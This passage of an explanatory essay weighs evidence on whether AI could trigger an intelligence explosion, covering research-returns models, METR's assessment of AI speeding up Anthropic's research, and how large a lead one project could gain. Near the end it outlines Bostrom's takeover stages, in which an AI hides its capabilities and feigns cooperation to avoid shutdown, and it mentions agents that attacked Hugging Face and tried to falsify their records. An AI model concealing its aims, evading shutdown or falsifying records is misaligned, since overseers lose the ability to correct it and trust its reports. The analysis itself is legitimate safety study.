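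Most of the central values are slightly above 1, but only one of them has a range that lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli gets his figure by estimating that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. He relies mainly on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. A ratio of 1.07 would be barely enough for an explosion, since each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate by only about 5%.

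Tadepalli also thinks that an explosion requires more than efficiency gains. Jones's equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes that plenty of work on one task can't fully make up for too little on another. AI would then have to become more efficient and also take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Efficiency gains alone would eventually leave research limited by the speed of human work, and automation alone would spread a fixed supply of AI labour over more and more tasks.

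To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, he uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the 96 tasks on which METR measured them. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still required humans. After allowing for the part of the trend due to extra computing power, he gets a returns figure of 3.45 for this condition, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

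This seems too optimistic. If each doubling automates 60% of what is left, five doublings leave about 1%. At the pace METR measured after 2023, five doublings take less than two years. Yet by Tadepalli's own figures, AI companies have been more than doubling their staff every year. METR's tasks may poorly represent the parts of research that companies still hire people to do.

When Tadepalli drew values at random from the ranges for all his inputs, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of cases where efficiency grew slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it grew fastest.

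### A threshold for research productivity

Tadepalli asks what past trends imply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much a better model has to speed up research for the loop to sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and multiply three numbers:

(returns to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency growth)

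If the product is greater than 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or computing power. They estimate the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last number at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each point raises research productivity by more than about 15%. At 15% per point, 4.5 points roughly double the research effort, which is enough to double efficiency again.

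Cunningham and colleagues have very little evidence about the middle number. Their rough check starts from Claude Opus 4.8 scoring 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff have reported becoming about four times as productive with AI. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. A gain of 15% a point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, though they think it is getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and higher productivity at human tasks raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, because research needs more than labour.

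But their conclusion is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. They cite estimates that range from 1.5 times a year, for the main stage of training at small scale, to ten times a year for the whole development process. If the tenfold figure is right and research inputs only tripled, the returns to research are about 2.1, and each index point needs to add only about 7%, which is less than the rough estimate of 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than before, the same progress implies lower returns.

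So the evidence doesn't show whether the loop is strong enough. The available measurements are rough, and the estimates are close to the threshold, where, as Ord points out, tiny differences in the true values lead to completely different futures.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt explosive growth. He argues that such an extreme claim needs extremely good evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that bottlenecks slow growth, that physical limits constrain it, and that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

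Thorstad supports his demand for evidence with the example of world population, which grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model implied that if this continued, population would become infinite in 2026. It is now about 8 billion, and he cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Many kinds of growth look explosive for a while and then slow down, so a few years of accelerating AI progress would not show that AI will keep accelerating through many further doublings.

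Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, and compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, pharmaceutical companies got more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. The semiconductor industry has kept doubling the capacity of its chips about every two years, but its research productivity in 2014 was an eighteenth of its 1971 level. Thorstad adds that AIs doing research would face the same decline, because the difficulty comes from the problems themselves.

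He is right that AI researchers would face harder and harder problems. But this shows only that β is above zero, while an explosion requires β to be below λ. His own semiconductor example meets this condition by a wide margin. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. The returns ratio is therefore about 5, much higher than most estimates for AI software. If better chips could have supplied all the labour needed to design and make their successors, progress would have accelerated, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. It didn't accelerate because human engineers did the research, and their number didn't double each time chip capacity did.

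Thorstad also argues that the semiconductor figures show recalcitrance rising, contrary to Bostrom, who had based his example of falling recalcitrance on the history of computing. But Thorstad defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one unit of improvement. At a steady doubling rate, the absolute improvement each year grew about three-million-fold while effort grew eighteenfold, so the effort per unit fell enormously. It rose only if equal percentage gains count as equal improvements.

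Thorstad's better criticism of Bostrom is that doubling a chip's capacity doesn't double a computer's intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and it is unclear what that could mean. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on the usual measures.

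This undermines Bostrom's example, but slow gains on a test don't rule out an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues build the same pattern into their calculation, where each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to their index. The loop can still sustain itself if each point increases research productivity enough. Thorstad would need evidence beyond the test scores that small gains in them lead to small gains in research ability.

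### Bottlenecks and limits

A computation can't finish before its slowest necessary part. Thorstad notes that if we can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how this might produce a short burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two kinds of work that cost the same, and AI is good at making only one of them cheaper. Even if AI makes that kind of work free, the total cost only halves. Some improvements also have a limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Progress might accelerate while AI works through the improvements that are easy to test, then stall until AI gets better at the rest.

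The burst might also be narrow. AI could become very good at the skills that help improve algorithms without becoming equally good at other things, so AI research could accelerate while the wider economy barely changed. This would be a serious failure for the paperclip machine, which needs to outwit people and run factories. Cunningham and colleagues allow that narrow progress might spread to other abilities, for example if a system built to do well on tests discovered how to learn new subjects from very few examples.

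Physical limits are further away, at least for software. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that dense circuits overheat and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These are good reasons to doubt that hardware will improve much within weeks, but a machine that improves its software doesn't need new factories. Ord lists several limits that a software explosion could reach sooner. Neural networks may be far less intelligent than the best possible program for the same computer, the available data may lack whole areas of knowledge, or the AI that starts the process may have limitations that stop it early. He warns against assuming that an explosion would stop only at perfect rationality.

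Nobody knows how high any of these ceilings are. A ceiling at ten times human ability would still allow a superintelligence, while one slightly above human level would prevent the scenario.

### The need for data

Benthall's limits on prediction imply that a machine whose calculations are already nearly perfect can improve its predictions mainly by getting more data and computing power, and it can't get either just by modifying itself.

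Some research on AI progress supports him. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Companies can filter their existing data more carefully, but probably only once. They also spend heavily on new training material, such as problems with answers that a program can check. AI could produce much of that material itself, so data is still partly within the loop of AI improving AI.

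Ord observes that much of the recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks with answers that a computer can verify. He suspects that performance on tasks without such a check might level off even with unlimited computing power. If he is right, software efficiency could grow without limit and still not produce a machine that surpassed people at everything.

Benthall is therefore more convincing about knowledge of the world than about AI research. A machine trying to make its own training more efficient can get new data by running experiments on its computers, which takes a lot of computing power but no outside observations.

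### Computing power for experiments

AI companies use most of their research computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models and the other 90% went into experiments. A million AI researchers could think of a million new ideas in a day, but if the company had enough chips to test only a hundred, most of the ideas would have to wait. Tadepalli calls experimental computing one of the biggest potential bottlenecks but leaves it out of his model.

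The disagreement is about how far researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. They might choose experiments more carefully, run smaller versions, or predict the results from theory. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this by studying how AI companies responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Depending on the assumptions, the estimates range from fixed proportions, where extra researchers are useless without extra chips, to researchers being able to largely replace experiments.

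These possibilities differ enormously. Suppose software efficiency is doubling each year when AI takes over the research and provides 1,000 times as much labour, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 as before. Let *E* be the computing power for experiments, which stays fixed. Both *L* and *E* start at 1.

| How labour and experiments combine | Total research effort | Time for ten doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
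| Labour alone is enough | *L* | 1 month |
| Each can partly replace the other | √(*LE*) | 1.8 years |
| Each is hard to replace | 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*E*) | 36 years |

In the last row, even unlimited labour can only double total research effort. In the middle row, extra labour still helps, but growth slows with each doubling because labour has only half its previous effect. The same values of λ and β would produce an explosion if experiments required no resources.

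These times would be shorter if better software reduced the computing each experiment needs. If that computing fell in full proportion to efficiency gains, the 36 years in the last row would fall to about 3.6. But researchers may need larger experiments as models become more advanced. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether the computing needed for experiments grows with the computing used for training.

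There is some evidence that limited computing power might hold back an AI's self-improvement. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the researchers could account for an efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but that only about 2.6-fold of this was independent of scale. The rest came from changes whose benefits depended on how much computing power developers used. If future discoveries are like this, a machine with a fixed number of chips might be unable to benefit from the new algorithms it designs.

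Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. They had little reason to look for the best algorithm for a fixed number of chips, while university researchers with small budgets already do more of this work. An AI that couldn't get more chips would look for improvements that worked on the ones it had. This is plausible, but it means we can't assume past rates of progress would continue, because the AI would be looking for a different kind of improvement and nobody knows how much of it there is to find.

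Extra AI labour might also achieve less than expected for reasons besides experiments. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress had roughly levelled off by a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour continued to produce improvements. Thousands of copies of these agents might all have found the same easy improvements.

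Over longer periods, a company can buy more chips and data, because better AI brings in more revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone. However, the economic loop depends on construction, electricity supplies and public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. New data centres would take too long to build to affect a takeoff lasting days, but they could contribute to one lasting years.

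### A large but finite burst

Much of this debate is about whether growth would accelerate indefinitely, but Bostrom's scenario requires much less. A machine that improved a thousandfold and then stopped might still be able to take over the world.

Such a burst could happen even if the returns ratio were below 1. In the case where β = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If AI suddenly provided 1,000 times as much research labour and experiments weren't a bottleneck, the first doubling would take about six days, and ten doublings would still take only about four months in total. AI would then be about a thousand times as efficient, even though the acceleration was never self-sustaining.

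This is the best reply to Thorstad, who argues against a long period of accelerating growth that takes machines many orders of magnitude beyond humans. He says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. If a modest jump were enough to make a machine dangerous, most of his objections would apply only after the machine was already dangerous. He anticipates this reply and answers, also fairly, that anyone who gives up the claim of explosive growth has to work harder to show that the resulting machine could defeat humanity.

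The burst depends on a sudden thousandfold increase in labour, which won't happen if AI masters research one task at a time. Four months is still far too slow for a hard takeoff. To fit ten doublings into a week, the first would have to take about 29 hours in the accelerating case and about 8 hours in the slowing one, including the time to build and test each new version. None of the estimates of research returns suggests that AI development could start nearly that fast.

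## What AI's contribution to AI research shows so far

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were using their models to help build the next ones, so part of the loop in Bostrom's argument already existed. The companies published figures on this work, and outside researchers checked some of those figures. The code that AI writes and the tasks it finishes are fairly easy to count. A takeoff depends on how much faster the models improve as a result, which is much harder to measure.

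### Anthropic's measures of its own work

Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself* reports this figure and an eightfold rise in the code each engineer produced, though Anthropic says the rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When code takes little effort to produce, engineers produce a lot that they would not have written by hand.

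A more ambitious measure is the share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" while people supervise. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figures depend on how well Claude judges its own work. Claude's share of the progress may also differ from its share of the work, since some pieces of research matter far more than others. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and AI research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was.

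Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up the same piece of AI training code. The best result was a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times by April 2026. Anyone can check the result by timing the code. But a 52-fold speed-up is possible only because the original code is very inefficient, and engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains the largest models. The researchers also chose the task and the measure of success, which is a large part of real research.

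Anthropic describes this gap by comparing Claude with its own staff. New employees carry out a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button. More experienced employees get a goal and work out the approach themselves, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Claude does well on clearly specified experiments, but Anthropic still finds large gaps when Claude has to use judgement in choosing goals.

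### Faster coding and faster research

Suppose a research project takes 20 days. The researcher spends 8 days writing code, 6 waiting for experiments to run, and 6 deciding what to try and interpreting the results.

| What AI speeds up | Coding | Experiments | Judgement | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 days | 6 days | 6 days | 20 days | None |
| Coding, 10 times | 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 12.8 | 1.56 times |
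| Coding, 52 times | 0.15 | 6 | 6 | 12.15 | 1.65 times |
| Coding, without limit | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 1.67 times |
| Coding, 10 times, and judgement, twice | 0.8 | 6 | 3 | 9.8 | 2.04 times |

If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*) times as fast. Here coding's share *s* is 0.4, so even instant coding would make the project only about 1.67 times as fast. Going from a tenfold to a 52-fold speedup in coding saves less than a day, while halving the time spent on judgement saves three days.

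A researcher could use the waiting time to run other projects. Each project used to need 14 days of her attention and now needs 6.8, so she could finish about twice as many if the company had enough chips for the extra experiments. But each project would still take almost 13 days from start to finish. This matters for a takeoff because even a company that runs many experiments side by side has to wait for their results before it can build a model on them.

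Self-reports from staff show a similar gap. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR's investigation found that over the same period, the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

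However, the twelvefold figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, which there are good reasons to distrust. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's trial with early-2025 models, experienced open-source developers were slower with AI tools but believed they had been faster.

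Newer models seem to speed developers up, but they have also made the speedup harder to measure. In a February progress report, METR (2026) explained that some developers refused to take part or withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the measured speedup was probably too small. Others ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

### Agents on real research tasks

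OpenAI measures whether its agents can finish tasks from its own research without help. Its *Research acceleration*, an update to a September post, estimates that the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. So the agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long.

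The average combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A company that needs all of these jobs done can't skip the ones its agents are bad at.

An agent's usefulness also depends on how much time people lose when it fails. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person has to start again if the agent failed. At March's success rate of 23%, using the agent would save about 6% of the person's time. At October's 46%, it would save 29%, and at 79% it would save 62%. So a steady rise in the success rate can quickly take agents from barely useful to very useful, even without a breakthrough in the models themselves.

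OpenAI's researchers behave as if the agents help. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These figures show how much researchers value the agents, but they don't measure how much progress the research makes. If spending on AI labour rises by 62% in a month and progress rises by less, each dollar buys less progress than before.

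All of OpenAI's tasks are pieces of projects that people had already decided to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) tested whether agents could handle a whole project. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one trial with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

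Two projects are a very small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please when someone else answers it differently. The models are also no longer the newest. Still, these trials came closest to what a seed AI would have to do, and something other than engineering held the agents back.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the economics blog Noahpinion, expects the remaining gap to close quickly. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, because researchers can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. In every such field, he says, AI has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as people and needs no nights or weekends off, so an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one.

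Patel is right that a lot of AI research ends in a number that anyone can check. But checking a proof takes very little computation, while testing a new training method may take weeks on thousands of chips. There is also no quick test of whether a research question was worth asking. His 50-fold figure measures hours of work, and more hours of work don't shorten an experiment, as in the example of the 20-day project.

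### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on the speed of the whole process is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal test scores, training data, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They also saw scores for three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October.

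METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's models had been gaining points about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

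METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was still growing and improving models, but its growth had not sped up enough to account for the extra progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not have kept it going for so long. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helped mostly by assisting people, and much less by working alone.

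This result surprised people who study the subject. METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, because ideas get harder to find and progress had depended on ever more compute. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

The estimate is uncertain, though. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration may be the company catching up. The index also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate progress on other kinds of work. METR also lists reasons the estimate might be too low, including signs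 that some growth rates had recently risen again.

The 80% figure is even harder to assess. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

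METR takes no payment for this work, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Its conclusion that AI is now speeding up research substantially seems sound, because several kinds of evidence support it. The estimate "twice as fast, 80% of it due to AI" is an informed guess.

### Whether Anthropic and METR disagree

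In September, Anthropic said it had not found a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Anthropic and METR measured different things at different times, which explains most of the apparent contradiction with METR's report.

METR's figure describes the total acceleration, while Anthropic's statement was about the part that AI caused. Suppose the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone has then raised the rate to about 1.8, which is less than a doubling. METR's estimate is also for October, and draws on models that Anthropic finished after its August risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July.

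*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the formal threshold for acceleration in AI research in Anthropic's safety policy. The company has to make, or expect to make, as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline rate. Anthropic compares its pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Using a fast baseline makes the acceleration look smaller than METR's comparison with an average does. The doubling counts if automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

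Anthropic and METR also disagreed about how to describe a figure very close to the threshold of 2. Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the company had plausibly exceeded 2 already. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and thought the public wording understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations, however, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

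Anthropic then changed its position, saying in a stock market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had said that the model on its own did not seem to meet the threshold and was not close to replacing all of the company's researchers and engineers. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about a trend. But Anthropic didn't specify in the filing how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

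Anthropic had a good reason to use forecasts, because test scores reflect research that has already happened. It admitted in an earlier filing that it had failed to recognise a significant acceleration until it was over. If it could miss a doubling as it happened, even with all the data, it might well miss the start of something faster.

### The trend across the industry

If AI were speeding up research everywhere, the best models from all companies should be improving faster and faster. Their improvement has sped up once, but AI was contributing little to AI research at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch has also calculated that the best score on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than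 before. A new method that people invented can therefore nearly double the pace of improvement.

The best score has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch's September 2026 data. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. So the public record shows hardly any further acceleration in the period when METR thinks Anthropic doubled its pace.

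This doesn't refute METR, because the best score can rise steadily while a company behind the leader speeds up, and public scores leave out unreleased models. thezvi observes that a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the data from Anthropic's public models, but not the data with its internal models included. AI's contribution may also be growing despite the steady rise, if it is making up for ideas getting harder to find. Still, the case for an acceleration rests on one company's data, most of which nobody else can see.

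Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances AI produces. That share would be much more informative than the share of code AI writes. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in late November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, and called on other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a faster fall would mean that pretraining was improving faster. It would not show whether AI was the cause, and the measure leaves out everything that models learn in later training.

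### What has changed since 2025

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that no AI architecture had ever shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". He said that the gains in every experiment had been modest and had levelled off after a cycle or two, that human researchers had made every major breakthrough of the previous three years, and that progress showed no sign of accelerating.

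He overstated the point about experiments even then, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had already improved its own code over 80 rounds. His evidence of diminishing returns was also weak. He noted that annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending grew almost fivefold. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

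A year later, his claim that progress isn't accelerating looks wrong, at least for Anthropic, and AI is doing much more of the research. His main claim still stands if we read every adjective in it strictly. No published result shows a system that keeps improving itself autonomously, without people setting its direction. But autonomy matters less to the argument than it seemed to, because people and AI together can run the improvement loop faster than people alone. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, though it warned that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times.

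AI's role in research at Anthropic and OpenAI is quite different from the self-improving seed that Bostrom described in 2009. Thousands of copies of several models write code, run experiments and monitor training, while employees decide what to build and whether to use the results. The copies help train a successor rather than rewrite themselves, and the company then replaces them with that successor. They don't need a final goal that favours self-improvement, because the company supplies the motive.

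Anthropic also hasn't clearly reached Bostrom's crossover, where AI would be doing most of the work. METR's 80% is AI's share of the acceleration only. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI accounts for about 40% of current progress. Even 40% makes AI sound more independent than it is. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, so Anthropic's research might stop almost completely without people, whereas losing AI would return it to something like its earlier pace.

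Progress is also far slower than in a hard takeoff. Anthropic would have to make progress about 52 times as fast as before to fit a year's worth at the old rate into a week, and the highest speedup that METR said would not surprise it was threefold. Anthropic finished training three internal models in roughly four months, or one every month or two. The public evidence doesn't establish that each model helped to build the next. If each did, the loop was already much shorter than the six months or a year that people often assume, but still weeks longer than in Bostrom's scenario.

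## Whether one system could outrun its rivals and overseers

A takeoff that lasts months gives other people time to react. Rival companies can copy the leader's methods or find their own, and the people responsible for the system can switch it off. In the paperclip story, the machine is far ahead of everyone before they understand what has happened, so nobody has time to do either.

### Takeoff speed and the size of the lead

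Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one project or system dominate the world. In his 2014 book he argues that a fast takeoff makes such a lead likely, because the leading project would probably be far enough ahead to finish its takeoff before the next one began.

To estimate typical gaps between rivals, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about 49 months after the United States did, but the two countries put people into space only about a month apart. The other four gaps were roughly 4, 4, 36 and 60 months. All six are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. He concludes that two projects are very unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, and that several would probably overlap in a slow one. In a moderate takeoff, either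 outcome is possible.

Suppose the second project is four months behind, a takeoff makes a system 1,000 times as capable, and neither project learns anything from the other.

| Length of takeoff | When the second project's takeoff begins | Leader's capability relative to the second project's when the leader finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 3.5 months after the leader has finished | More than 1,000 times |
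| Two years, every doubling equally long | 4 months after the leader's begins | 3.2 times |
| Two years, each doubling 76% as long as the last | 4 months after the leader's begins | 22 times |

In the two-week takeoff, the leader has no serious competitor when it finishes. In the steady two-year takeoff, the leader is never much more than three times as capable as its rival, and several weaker projects together might be able to hold it back.

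The 76% in the last row comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which averages published estimates of research returns to estimate how growth might speed up once AI does all AI research. The calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data. If growth follows this pattern, a leader that stays four months ahead is about 1.5 times as capable as its rival when the rival starts, and 22 times as capable when it finishes.

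Bostrom makes the same point with two cyclists climbing a hill. The distance between them grows when the one in front starts down the other side. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year and the second project is six months behind. A system takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, where it begins to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. So a takeoff of moderate speed could also produce a single winner if most of the growth comes at the end.

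The growth comes after the crossover, which makes it easier for one project to pull ahead. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her guide to this chapter, Katja Grace pointed out that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world is therefore probably improving about as fast. A project that still depends on other people's chips, published research and newly trained staff will find it hard to get far ahead of those people.

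Bostrom accepts that rivals can also erode a leader's advantage by copying it, but he doubts that copying always helps them. A project that falls too far behind may not understand the leader's discoveries, or may lack the technology to use them. He adds that an AI system may leak fewer secrets than a human organisation, whose employees change jobs or take bribes, because the system's parts need not have interests of their own.

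A large supply of computers doesn't guarantee a large lead either. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as today's. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. But a rival with half as many chips could run half as many as soon as it had a similar system, so the leader's special advantage would last only until then.

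### The stages of Bostrom's takeover story

Bostrom's book describes a takeover in four stages.

1. **Human-led development.** Researchers build a seed AI and guide its early progress.
2. **Recursive self-improvement.** The AI overtakes its programmers at designing AI, and an intelligence explosion makes it strongly superintelligent.
3. **Hidden preparation.** The AI makes a long-term plan and gathers what it needs, while concealing how capable it has become. It may pretend to be cooperative.
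4. **Open action.** The AI is now strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy, and it starts to pursue its goal directly. It might attack people first, or simply ignore them and use up what they need to live.

The AI hides its aims in the third stage because people could still switch it off or change its goal. A machine that expects to be unstoppable later has a good reason to behave well until then. Its overseers would therefore learn very little about its goal from good behaviour during this period.

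This story depends heavily on the second stage coming before the third. Bostrom assumes that the AI would not choose a plan so poor that people today could predict its failure, which is reasonable if the AI is already superintelligent when it starts to plan. In a takeoff lasting two years, the AI would have to start hiding its aims when it was about as clever as its overseers, and keep hiding them through many tests and new versions. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify their records, but they left enough evidence for investigators to reconstruct much of what they did.

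Bostrom also asks whether a project with a decisive advantage would use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years but did not take over the world. A war of conquest would have brought appalling losses, and governments rarely risk everything for a chance of gaining more. Human conspirators also risk betrayal by their allies. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might accept a much larger risk, and as a single agent it would have no allies who could betray it.

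However, a company's AI may not be a single agent, because it can consist of many copies of several models. The copies that attacked Hugging Face mostly cooperated, but only for a few days, which is much easier than keeping a conspiracy together through a takeover.

### Hanson's objection

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's definition of the event he expected. Within weeks or hours, one AI would become "way the hell smarter than anything else around", and it could soon produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

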